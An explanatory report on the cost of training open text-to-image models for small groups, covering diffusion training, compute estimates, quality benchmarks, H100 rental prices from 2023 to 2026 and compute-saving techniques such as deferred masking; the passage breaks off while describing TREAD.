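# Whether non-profit and volunteer groups can afford to train frontier generative models

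## What it costs to train an image generator

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. It relies on a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train the network by feeding it batches of captioned images and adjusting the weights after each batch, often for weeks. Training runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) and is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Many developers rent their GPUs, so GPU-hours are easy to convert into a cost.

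Large companies have trained most of the leading generators. Universities, non-profits and volunteer groups have far smaller budgets. The cost of reaching a given level of quality falls as chips and methods improve, so a small group may be able to afford a model that was too expensive a few years earlier, but the large companies keep building better ones.

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was a strong image model that anyone could download, run on a good home graphics card and adapt to a new style or subject. A year later, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) counted over 4,000 text-to-image models and repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and noted in *GenEval* that most of the popular ones still used Stable Diffusion's architecture. The method behind Stable Diffusion came largely from a university group in Munich, and Stability AI, a London company,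 supplied the computing time to train it. The Munich group, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), had written in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training the most powerful models took resources "only available to a small fraction of the field".

An open-weight model is one that others can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so another group can repeat the run or find out which choices mattered. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) class Alibaba's Qwen-Image as open-weight. Their own 3-billion-parameter model, i1, built at Princeton, is fully open.

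### How training works

Most of today's image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Training repeats one short cycle, usually on several hundred images at once:

1. An autoencoder, a separate network, compresses the image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder shrinks each side eightfold, so a picture 512 pixels square becomes a 64-by-64 grid.
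2. The training program picks a noise level at random and mixes that much random static into the latent.
3. A text encoder, another separate network, turns the caption into a list of numerical vectors.
4. The main network, the denoiser, takes in the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption's vectors, and predicts the static that the program added.
5. The program measures the error and shifts every weight in the denoiser slightly, in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

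Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖², where ε is the added noise, z_t is the latent at noise level t, y is the caption, τ is the text encoder, and ε_θ is the denoiser with weights θ. The denoiser uses the caption through cross-attention. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how each location in the image forms a query and matches it against the words of the prompt, so the part of the image that is turning into a hat can draw on the word "red".

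To make a new picture, the program starts from static and runs the denoiser many times. Each pass removes some of the noise, guided by the prompt. After the last pass, the autoencoder's second half expands the clean latent into pixels. Many recent models use flow matching, which the University of Virginia's *image generation guide* (2026) describes as a mathematically cleaner variant of diffusion that learns straight paths from noise to image and needs fewer steps. The reasoning about training cost is the same for both.

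Compressing images into latents did a lot to make training affordable. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels and used much of their computation on detail too fine for the eye to notice. Rombach and colleagues put the training of the strongest of these at 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, or 3,600 to 24,000 GPU-hours. The autoencoder that does the compression needs training only once, and then anyone can reuse it. Patel, Yuen and colleagues explain in *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)* that training updates only one of Stable Diffusion 2's three networks, the denoiser. They took the other two ready-made. The Princeton team likewise took i1's autoencoder from Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 and its text encoder from Google. So when a small group says it trained a model "from scratch", somebody else has usually paid to train two of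 the three networks.

### What the compute depends on

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. A run's training compute is the total number of FLOP it uses. For an image model, that is roughly the FLOP per view times the number of views, where a view is one pass of one image through the cycle above. Showing the network the same picture five times counts as five views.

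Doubling the number of weights in a denoiser roughly doubles the arithmetic needed to process an image, since nearly every weight is used for every image. Computation rises more steeply with resolution. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of positions in the latent grid, and the part of the calculation that compares every position with every other grows sixteenfold.

Zeng and colleagues trained i1 first on images 256 pixels square, then at 512 and finally at 1,024. The first stage covered about a billion views and took 383 hours on a cluster of TPUs, Google's alternative to GPUs. The last covered only 38 million views but still took 151 hours on the same type of cluster. Each view therefore took roughly ten times as long, for an image with sixteen times the area. Processing the prompt takes the same amount of computation at any resolution, which probably explains why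 the ratio is not higher. Because large images take so much longer, developers do most of their training on small ones and leave large ones to the end.

More image views improve the model, but with diminishing returns. Benchmark scores for i1 had mostly levelled off after about 500,000 steps of the low-resolution stage, but the team continued to 2 million steps, when scores stopped rising, so three quarters of that stage's compute went to fairly small gains. The quoted cost of "a model as good as X" can vary a lot depending on which point on this curve the developer counts as matching X.

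### Measures of quality

A cost figure is not very useful unless readers know how good the resulting model is, and image quality is hard to measure. Four metrics recur in the literature.

The oldest measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It measures the statistical distance between a set of generated images and a set of real photographs, so lower is better. FID ignores the prompt and can disagree with human judgment. SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, had a worse FID than the two older versions it was compared with in *SDXL* (2023), but people clearly preferred its pictures. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One* (2026) lists the doubts about FID but notes that it remains standard because it takes little compute and is repeatable.

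GenEval (Ghosh and colleagues) tests whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. Its 553 short prompts cover six skills, such as counting objects or giving two objects different colours. Object-detection software marks each image right or wrong, and the score is the percentage marked right. These marks agreed with human judges 83% of the time, while human judges agreed with each other 88% of the time. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 50% in 2023. Small models now score above 80%, and the test is much less useful. *EPIC* (2026) had the language model GPT-5.5 recheck 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong. The model judged 190 of them correct, so *EPIC* treats GenEval as a secondary benchmark. Zeng and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one popular dataset raises GenEval scores without raising scores on other tests.

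DPG-Bench, from *ELLA* (2024), uses long prompts, averaging 67 words. The model being tested generates four images per prompt, a second AI model answers questions about whether they include the prompt's details, and the score is the average out of 100. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 63 and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 scored 83.5. Top scores on this benchmark are also close together. The Princeton model scored 86.7, above the 85.2 of OpenAI's GPT Image 1, although Zeng and colleagues concede that its images still look noticeably worse than those of leading models with similar scores.

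Human votes are the remaining measure, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls them the closest proxy to what users want. On the public site Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees two images from two unnamed models and picks one. The site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings, like those in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Voters also have biases. For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. In ratings simulated from those rankings, a set of more attractive generated faces beat a set of less attractive real ones by 124 points.

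A rating based on votes is relative to the models being compared that month, so it is useful for showing which model is ahead but not for marking a fixed level of quality. A benchmark score stays comparable over the years but stops separating the best models once they all score well.

### The training bill

The dollar figure that developers quote for a model follows from one identity:

**training bill = compute needed for the quality × price per unit of compute**

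*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates training cost as the number of chip-hours times the rental price of a chip-hour. Better methods, better data and faster chips reduce the number of chip-hours needed, while cheaper chips lower the rental price.

Suppose a group wants to train a model on 3 billion image views, at 2.4 trillion FLOP per view, for a total of 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second would need 72 million seconds, or 20,000 hours, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour. If the work divides cleanly, a hundred chips would cost the same as one and finish in a little over eight days instead of a little over two years. These round numbers are close to Patel and colleagues' estimates for Stable Diffusion 2, which were 2.8 billion views, 21,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip and a cost under $42,000.

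If a new method reached the same quality with half the FLOP and the hourly rent fell to $1, the two savings would multiply and the bill would drop to $10,000. A newer chip that did three times the work per hour at the same rent would cut the bill to a third of that. Because chips differ in speed, GPU-hours on different chips are not directly comparable, so analysts often convert them to hours on a single model, usually Nvidia's H100 of 2022.

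A group can avoid paying for some or all of its computing if someone else bears the cost. A public programme or a company may grant it an allocation, meaning free computing time. Google's TPU Research Cloud, for instance, provided most of the computing for i1. In the example, an allocation of 15,000 GPU-hours would leave the group to rent 5,000, for $10,000. Volunteers can also pool machines over the internet, but ordinary connections are slow. If the machines spent half their time waiting for one another, the job would take 40,000 GPU-hours instead of 20,000, or 200 hours from each of 200 volunteers with a suitable chip.

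The identity normally covers only the final run, which produces the released model, and leaves out failed attempts and experiments. Cottier and colleagues, using records of large language models, estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. If the same range holds for image models, developing the $40,000 model would take $48,000 to $160,000 of computing.

### Cheaper models and a moving frontier

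Two questions follow from the identity, and people often confuse them. One is whether a fixed level of quality, such as that of Stable Diffusion in 2022, becomes cheap to reach. The other is whether small groups close the gap to the frontier, the best models of the day. A fixed level of quality can become cheap while small groups remain behind the frontier.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the investment in dollars, f_h gives the compute those dollars buy at current hardware prices, and f_a gives the performance that current algorithms get from that compute. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more people can afford it. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet,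 a standard test set, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys more performance, which helps rich developers as much as poor ones.

If a firm spends $40 million on a training run and a volunteer group can spend $40,000, a tenfold gain in efficiency lets the group train a model that would have cost $400,000 before, and the firm one that would have cost $400 million. The firm still has a thousandfold advantage, but the group eventually matches the firm's old model. If R is the ratio of their budgets and costs fall by a factor of g each year, the lag is log R / log g years. For a thousandfold difference in budgets, that is three years if costs fall tenfold a year and about ten years if they halve.

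The calculation depends on budgets staying fixed and everyone using the same methods, and Pilz and colleagues doubt both assumptions. Spending by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest investors, and leading developers increasingly keep their best techniques secret. If the firm in the example doubled its spending every year while costs fell tenfold, the lag would grow by almost four months a year. But when a leader publishes its weights, everyone else can avoid the cost of training altogether, which is how most people got Stable Diffusion.

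Small groups do catch up in one case, when a task has a performance ceiling beyond which extra quality is invisible or useless. The leaders stall there, while the access effect continues to help everyone else. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Voters can still tell image generators apart, although the crowding at the top of GenEval and DPG-Bench might suggest that image generation is nearing such a ceiling. In the art category of the Arena (2026) table for 29 November, the top model had a rating of 1,422 and the fifteenth 1,258. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer the top model's image to the fifteenth's about 72% of the time.

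## The price of renting an AI chip, 2023 to 2026

Groups without their own hardware pay to rent GPUs by the hour, and analysts usually track the price of one chip, Nvidia's H100. H100 rents fell steeply from 2023 to late 2025 and then rose for most of 2026, so the same training run cost more in late 2026 than a year earlier.

### How renting works

Hyperscalers are the big general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are newer firms that mostly rent out GPUs. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai let owners of spare GPUs, including individuals and small firms, rent them to others.

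On-demand rental is the most flexible arrangement because the customer pays by the hour and stops when the job ends. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 GPU market participants, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that providers set a fixed on-demand price and seldom change it. When demand rises, they usually run out of machines before they raise the price.

Spot (or interruptible) rental costs less because the provider can take the GPU back at short notice. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a typical spot discount of 46% in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100. A run that saves its progress every hour loses an average of half an hour of work per interruption, plus restart time, so one interruption a day wastes only a few per cent of the rent. Spot prices can also jump. According to SemiAnalysis, customers in March 2026 were competing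 to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot time on the B200, a newer Nvidia chip.

Most of the money goes into contracts of three months to five years, and customers typically pay about a quarter up front. Even a short contract is large for a volunteer group. GPUs usually come in servers of eight, and renting one server for a year means 70,080 GPU-hours, or about $165,000 at the March 2026 rate of $2.35 per GPU-hour. The longest contracts, of four or five years, go mainly to AI labs, which may rent 24,000 chips or more in one deal.

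A capacity block is a compromise between these arrangements. The customer books a cluster for a set number of days and pays in advance. Some resellers have auctioned similar blocks of days or weeks, as Cheah described in *$2 H100s*.

A small group can rent chips on demand, at spot prices, in capacity blocks or through marketplaces. A run of 1,000 GPU-hours takes 125 hours on an eight-GPU server, a little over five days, which is too short to justify a one-year contract. One-year prices are still useful to follow because they respond to shortages sooner than posted prices do.

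A group that can afford to rent GPUs may still find none available. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found on-demand GPUs of every type sold out. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, and half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none.

### The H100 since 2023

The usual figure for the 2023 peak in H100 rental prices is $8 an hour. Cheah, a co-founder of Featherless.AI, which sells access to open models, wrote in 2024 that the price started at about $4.70 an hour and rose above $8 as start-ups rushed to train models before their next funding round. Cheah gave no data for the peak, and Featherless.AI has a commercial interest in the GPU market.

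The best check is the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite combines prices from many providers, with extra weight on hyperscalers, which tend to be expensive. It peaked at $6.62 in the second half of 2023. Over the same months, the middle half of one-year contracts cost between $2.65 and $3.30 an hour. So a buyer in a hurry could believably have paid $8 at the worst moment, but the typical contract cost far less. Cheah's account fits the contract data less well, because it describes providers pressing customers in 2023 to sign for three to five years at more than $4 an hour, with at least half the money up front.

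By the start of 2024 several providers were charging about $2.85 an hour for an H100. In August 2024 a buyer bidding for a short rental could get one for $1 to $2 an hour. Cheah attributes the fall to the arrival of delayed shipments and to start-ups that no longer needed the chips they had reserved. Some had finished training, and others had given up on building their own models after companies such as Meta released strong open-weight models that were much cheaper to adapt. These start-ups had already committed the money, so they were willing to sublet below the market rate to recover part of it.

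One-year contracts kept getting cheaper until October 2025, when SemiAnalysis recorded a low of $1.70 an hour. Cheah had estimated that a company would lose money renting out newly bought H100s below about $1.65 an hour, and that buying, installing and maintaining each one cost about $50,000 before electricity.

One-year contract prices then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, almost 40% above the low. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of completed neocloud rentals at $2.74 and a median advertised on-demand price of $3.53. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an implied H100 price of $2.95.

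The table shows the cost of 1,000 H100-hours at each date. The one-year rows are hypothetical for a small group, since nobody sells 1,000 hours on one-year terms.

| Date | Kind of price | Per GPU-hour | 1,000 GPU-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 peak | Highest reported rents | over $8 | over $8,000 | Cheah |
| Second half of 2023 | Composite of many providers | $6.62 | $6,620 | SemiAnalysis |
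| Second half of 2023 | One-year contract | $2.65–3.30 | $2,650–3,300 | SemiAnalysis |
| Early 2024 | Several providers | $2.85 | $2,850 | Cheah |
| August 2024 | Auctioned days or weeks | $1–2 | $1,000–2,000 | Cheah |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | $1,700 | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | On demand | $2.20–3.00 | $2,200–3,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | $2,350 | SemiAnalysis |
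| Mid-October 2026 | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | $2,740 | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised on-demand median | $3.53 | $3,530 | EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | Implied rental price | $2.95 | $2,950 | EconoTimes |

*英伟达算力芯片长期合约面临价格回落 虚实几何？*, a December 2026 article in China's Securities Times, reports that H100 prices on the tracking site GetDeploying had risen 32% since December 2025. This is a fairer estimate of the increase than the doubling from $1.70 to $3.53, which compares a one-year contract with a posted hourly price. A small group renting by the hour was paying about a third more than a year earlier, but still only about half the composite price for late 2023.

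### Why price indices disagree

The two October figures, $2.74 and $3.53, are for the same chip in the same week. The lower one covers completed rentals and gives more weight to large ones. The higher one is the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers, and a provider can advertise a price that few customers pay. EconoTimes warns against comparing them directly.

Posted prices also lag the market. Between October 2025 and March 2026, one-year contract prices rose by almost 40%, while SemiAnalysis' composite price slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. SemiAnalysis' price history shows that on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April. The composite stayed fairly steady partly because it included posted prices for machines that customers could no longer rent.

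Estimates of the average rent also depend on which providers are included and how they are weighted. Sarı found that advertised rents for the H200, an H100 with more memory, ranged on the same day from $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft. Sarı takes the median across providers, so Beam counts as much as Microsoft. SemiAnalysis gives hyperscalers more weight and uses one price per provider each hour. CF Benchmarks, which publishes an index of on-demand H100 rents, collects quotes from providers and marketplaces and can include several from the same provider.

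H100 prices can refer to different versions of the chip. Nvidia sells a version called SXM, which it links closely to its neighbours in a server, and versions that fit an ordinary slot. The transaction index and CF Benchmarks cover only SXM chips, while Sarı mixes the versions. Silicon Data (2025), which launched a daily H100 index in May of that year, adjusts 3.5 million price records to a standard configuration. This adjustment doesn't cover the quality of the cluster. Clusters with identical chips can deliver different amounts of work because of their networking and layout, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*, and Silicon Data has built a separate product to measure the difference.

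Sources disagree more about the prices of scarcer chips. Ornn, a trading platform, put its H200 index at $6.70 an hour at the start of December 2026, according to the Securities Times, while Sarı's median for November was $4.61. Contract length complicates the comparison further, since a long commitment does not always earn a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the on-demand rate to be sure of having chips later.

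A small group should base its budget on advertised prices, because those are what it will be offered, and then look for something cheaper. In November 2026, Sarı's median price for an on-demand H100 was $3.92 an hour, while the provider Lium offered them at a median of $1.79. At Lium's rate, the 1,000-hour run would cost $1,790, about what it would have cost on a one-year contract when the market was at its lowest.

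### Rising rents and improving chips

*Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing performance each year since 2023, after inflation. But performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300.

An H100 does a fixed amount of computing per hour, so its hourly rent would have fallen by about a third every year if it had followed Epoch's trend. One-year contracts averaged about $3 an hour in the second half of 2023. On that trend they would have cost a little over $1.10 by April 2026, but the middle of SemiAnalysis' range for that month was $2.40.

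Epoch's figure measures the purchase price of a chip, whereas rent depends on how many people want to use the existing chips, and adding more takes months. An old chip is also worth more when the newer alternative becomes expensive. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100. TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, citing the Financial Times, put the B200's rent in early 2025 at about $3.20 an hour. At that price, an H100 doing the same job was worth only about $1.40 an hour, and most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling. By 28 November 2026 the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, so by the same reasoning an H100 was worth up to $4.20.

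SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand to greater use of AI models. Open-weight models became popular, people generated and edited images and video in bulk, and AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code began running long chains of tasks that use computing power at every step. Companies were willing to pay because the work was worth several times what it cost. AI labs, which had mostly signed very long contracts, began competing for shorter ones as well. They also renewed their old H100 contracts, so those chips did not return to the market. Some customers renewed at the same price they had agreed to two or three years before.

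A memory shortage limited the supply of AI chips for rent. AI servers need a lot of memory, and in the first quarter of 2026 SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some rental companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected a good enough return. By the end of March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

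Credit affects both the supply of AI chips for rent and the demand for them. Neoclouds borrow to buy chips and use long contracts with AI labs to reassure lenders, and the labs pay for those contracts largely with money from investors. When financing is easy, more chips get built, but the labs also bid more for them. When credit tightens, the labs bid less, and a rental company with debts to pay may cut its prices to keep cash coming in. Less borrowing also means fewer new chips a year or so later, so a credit squeeze could lower rents at first and raise them afterwards.

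### Unsold servers in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of AI servers. A day later, the Chinese news agency Cailian (财联社) relayed the main numbers in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. Cailian attributed this to new US export controls, which had left chips stranded in the American market, and to higher financing costs and slow data-centre construction, which had weakened demand from AI companies.

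Cailian also reported that SpaceX, which rents out some of its chips, had cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to $10–12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising. Cheah, whose company had just signed three-to-five-year leases on Blackwell chips, reported paying 20% less than the average rent in October.

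Hourly prices fell much less than the reported prices of multi-year contracts on the newest chips. Ornn's B200 price dropped 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, but the Securities Times found it down about 2% over a month. The B300 was down nearly 11%, and the H200 was up almost 8%. The H100 rose 2.1% in the week to 28 November. Volunteer groups do not sign multi-year contracts, and the older chips they rent were still getting more expensive.

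Cheaper contracts could still help small groups if the surplus reaches the resale market, as it did in 2024. On 3 December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said AI start-ups were quietly looking for others to take over their spare capacity. This resembles the start of the 2024 price fall, but it is weak evidence alone, because SemiAnalysis had also seen companies subletting parts of their clusters for profit in March, during the shortage.

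### The H100, the B200 and the gaming card

Cost per FLOP is the fairest way to compare chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the B200 at about 2,250 trillion, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, at about 330 trillion. The cost of a quintillion (10¹⁸) FLOP is the hourly rent divided by the number of quintillion FLOP the chip can perform in 3,600 seconds at its rated speed. The table uses Sarı's November medians for on-demand listings and, where available, the EconoTimes price for 28 November.

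| Chip | Listed rent per hour | Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP | Implied rent, 28 November | Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.92 | $1.10 | $2.95 | $0.83 |
| B200 | $7.99 | $0.99 | $9.52 | $1.18 |
| RTX 4090 | $0.48 | $0.40 | – | – |

Real training runs reach only part of a chip's rated speed, often around a third, so useful work costs several times more than the rated speed implies for every chip. The ranking holds only if all three chips lose about the same share of their rated speed.

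Whether the H100 or the B200 is cheaper depends on the index. In early 2025, the B200 rented for $3.20 an hour, or about $0.40 per quintillion FLOP. Its rent has since roughly tripled, so only people who bought B200s before the shortage still have the saving the newer chip once offered. The H100 remains a sensible default for a small group. SemiAnalysis noted in March that training jobs often got their best value from it, even with Blackwell chips such as the B200 available.

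The RTX 4090 is much cheaper per FLOP. Replacing 1,000 H100-hours would take about 3,000 hours on RTX 4090s, which would cost $1,440 instead of $3,920 at list prices. Eight RTX 4090s would need almost 16 days, compared with about five for eight H100s. The RTX 4090 is also easier to find. Sarı could confirm stock for 57% of its listings, compared with 30% for the H100 and 15% for the B200.

The first difficulty with gaming cards is memory. A 4090 has 24 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80. In a standard training setup, each weight takes up 16 bytes, for the weight itself, its latest correction and two running averages. A denoiser of 0.9 billion weights, about the size of Stable Diffusion's, needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card with a little room for the images. Princeton's i1, at 3 billion weights, needs 48 gigabytes. It would fit on an H100, but a group using gaming cards would have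 to split it between several or use methods that save memory but slow training.

The cards also have to share their results after every step. SXM H100s exchange data over a dedicated link at up to 900 gigabytes a second, while 4090s go through the motherboard at no more than about 64. The slower connection probably causes only a modest delay when training a small denoiser on a single server. Spreading the job over several servers is worse, since machines rented on marketplaces often have slow networks. Nvidia's cheaper data-centre chips have a similar weakness. Cheah describes the L40S as offering a third of the H100's performance for a fifth of the price, and as a poor choice for training across servers.

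At a listed H100 price of $3.92, the 4090 is cheaper for the same training work as long as its efficiency, the share of its rated speed it achieves in practice, is at least 37% of the H100's. At $2.95, the threshold rises to 49%. The 4090 should reach either threshold when training a model that fits on one card and trains inside one server, but it may not with a larger model.

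## Techniques that cut the compute an image model needs

Rental prices for H100 GPUs rose for most of 2026, so any recent fall in the cost of training an image generator had to come mainly from using less compute to reach a given quality. Developers do this by reducing the compute per training step, usually by processing less of each image, or by reaching the same quality in fewer steps. Published reductions in compute are as high as 37-fold, but they depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison.

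### Counting tokens

Most recent denoisers are transformers, the type of network also used in chatbots. A transformer cuts the latent into small square patches and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers called blocks then updates the tokens. The attention part of each block compares every token with every other, so N tokens need N² comparisons. The feed-forward part handles each token separately, so its work grows only in proportion to N.

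If the autoencoder shrinks each side of an image eightfold and each patch covers 2 by 2 latent positions, each token covers 16 by 16 pixels. A 512-pixel image therefore gives (512/16)² = 1,024 tokens, and a 1,024-pixel image gives 4,096. Using 32-pixel patches or dropping 75% of the tokens cuts the count to a quarter. The table gives the number of tokens, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

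| Image side | 16-pixel tokens | 16-pixel, 75% dropped | 32-pixel tokens | 32-pixel, 75% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 pixels | 1,024 (1.05 million) | 256 (65,536) | 256 (65,536) | 64 (4,096) |
| 1,024 pixels | 4,096 (16.8 million) | 1,024 (1.05 million) | 1,024 (1.05 million) | 256 (65,536) |

Dropping 75% of the tokens cuts the comparisons between them to a sixteenth, but the total saving is much smaller because feed-forward work dominates at lengths of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. *Asuka-FM* (Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues, 2026) describes a small image model trained on a single RTX 4090 and gives the arithmetic in one block as proportional to N(2D + N + 4F). N is the number of tokens, D is the number of values representing each token (768 in this model), and F is the width of the feed-forward part (2,048). At 1,024 tokens, the N inside the brackets, which represents the comparisons,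 is about a tenth of the bracketed sum. Dropping 75% of the tokens therefore makes the block about 4.3 times cheaper to compute at 1,024 tokens and about 5.1 times cheaper at 4,096.

### Latents and the return to pixels

Training on latents is the oldest of these techniques and almost everyone uses it, but running the autoencoder also takes time. Rodrigo González and colleagues found that encoding 1,024-pixel images during training on an RTX 4090 took about 60% of the running time, while the denoiser took 35%. Encoding all the images in advance avoids repeating this work but can take terabytes of fast storage.

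A latent that keeps more of the image's detail can produce sharper pictures, but it gives the denoiser more to learn. Large developers have moved from 4 numbers per latent position to 16 or 32.

Some developers now skip the autoencoder and train directly on pixels, using 32-pixel patches. Each patch holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If the network predicts the added noise, it must carry thousands of unrelated random values through to its output. Real images are much more regular, so Li and He proposed in 2025 that the network predict the clean image instead, which makes large patches workable.

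Photoroom, a photo-editing company, tested many techniques and described the results in Hugging Face's *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models* (2026). Its standard model, with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 256-pixel images in latent space at 3.95 batches a second. Training directly on 1,024-pixel images ran at 1.33 batches a second, about a third of the speed for sixteen times as many pixels. Predicting the clean image did not clearly help in latent space. When Rodrigo González and colleagues moved their model from latents to pixels, they got better results by predicting the velocity, a mix of noise and image that flow-matching models normally predict, than by predicting the clean image.

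### Masking and MicroDiT

Masking means deleting a random share of an image's tokens and training only on the rest. This reduces the compute each training step needs, but deleting 75% of the tokens hides most of the image from the network, and quality falls sharply. Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Stretching Each Dollar*, proposed deferred masking. A small transformer called a patch-mixer, about 13% of the size of the main network, first processes all the tokens, so each one picks up information about the rest of the image. The training program then deletes 75% of the tokens and passes the rest through the main network.

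The group, mostly at Sony AI, used this to train MicroDiT, a model with 1.16 billion parameters, on 22 million real images and 15 million from other image generators. Training took 2.6 days on eight H100s, in four stages that each used 2,048 images per step.

| Image side | Tokens masked | Steps | FLOP | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | 75% | 250,000 | 1.47 × 10²⁰ | 1.11 | $800 |
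| 256 pixels | none | 30,000 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.38 | $271 |
| 512 pixels | 75% | 50,000 | 1.18 × 10²⁰ | 0.88 | $630 |
| 512 pixels | none | 5,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.26 | $189 |

The training run in *Stretching Each Dollar* took 3.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP and cost $1,890, or about 500 H100 GPU-hours at $3.75 each. The paper bases the hourly price on a rent of $1.50 for an A100 and a measured 2.5-fold speed-up on the H100. The unmasked steps, which repair the damage from masking, were a tenth of the steps but a quarter of the cost.

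MicroDiT scored an FID of 12.7 on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, compared with 11.2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 9.1 for version 2.1 (lower is better). On GenEval it scored 46%, between Stable Diffusion 1.5's 43% and 2.1's 50%. It almost always drew a single requested object correctly, but it put two objects in the right positions only 9% of the time and could not write even simple words. Overall, it was roughly as good as the early Stable Diffusion models and used 1/118 of the computing time of version 1.5.

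Masking accounts for only part of that 118-fold saving. The group also used a newer architecture and far fewer training images. Its ablations, tests that change one ingredient at a time, used a small model trained for 60,000 steps on pictures of ten kinds of object, unless the list says otherwise:

- **Deferred masking.** Clip-FID, a variant of FID that uses a different vision model, was 3.79 without masking. With 75% masking it was 16.5 for the ordinary kind and 5.03 for the deferred kind.
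- **Training settings.** Better settings, including a higher learning rate and a larger patch-mixer, improved FID at 75% masking from 8.82 to 7.09.
- **Larger patches.** Doubling the patch width removes as many tokens as 75% masking does, but it gave a worse FID, 9.38 against 7.09.
- **A smaller network.** An unmasked network small enough to need the same compute scored 7.09, against 6.96 for the masked one. At 87.5% masking the smaller network won, 7.52 to 8.35.
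- **Wider late layers.** Giving the later blocks more of the parameters, at the same total compute, improved FID from 19.6 to 15.9 under ordinary masking.
- **Mixture of experts.** Some blocks had eight alternative feed-forward parts, with each part handling only some of the tokens. This did nothing for the small model but improved the full model's FID from 13.7 to 12.7.
- **Richer latents.** Moving the full model from 4 to 16 numbers per latent position lowered its GenEval score from 46% to 40%.
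- **Generated images.** Adding them to the full model's training data left FID and GenEval almost unchanged. But when OpenAI's GPT-4o compared pictures for one set of prompts, it preferred the model with the extra data in 63% of cases and the one without in 21%.

Deferred masking only narrowly beat the smaller network, which is the most important comparison here. In the 2025 conference version, Sehwag and colleagues add that generated images alone were enough for high-quality results.

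### TREAD and SPRINT

*TREAD* (Krause, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reduces training compute without deleting any tokens. At each training step, a random half of the tokens skip a long run of middle blocks and rejoin the others a few blocks before the end. The network still has to denoise every token, and it uses all its blocks for every token when it generates images.

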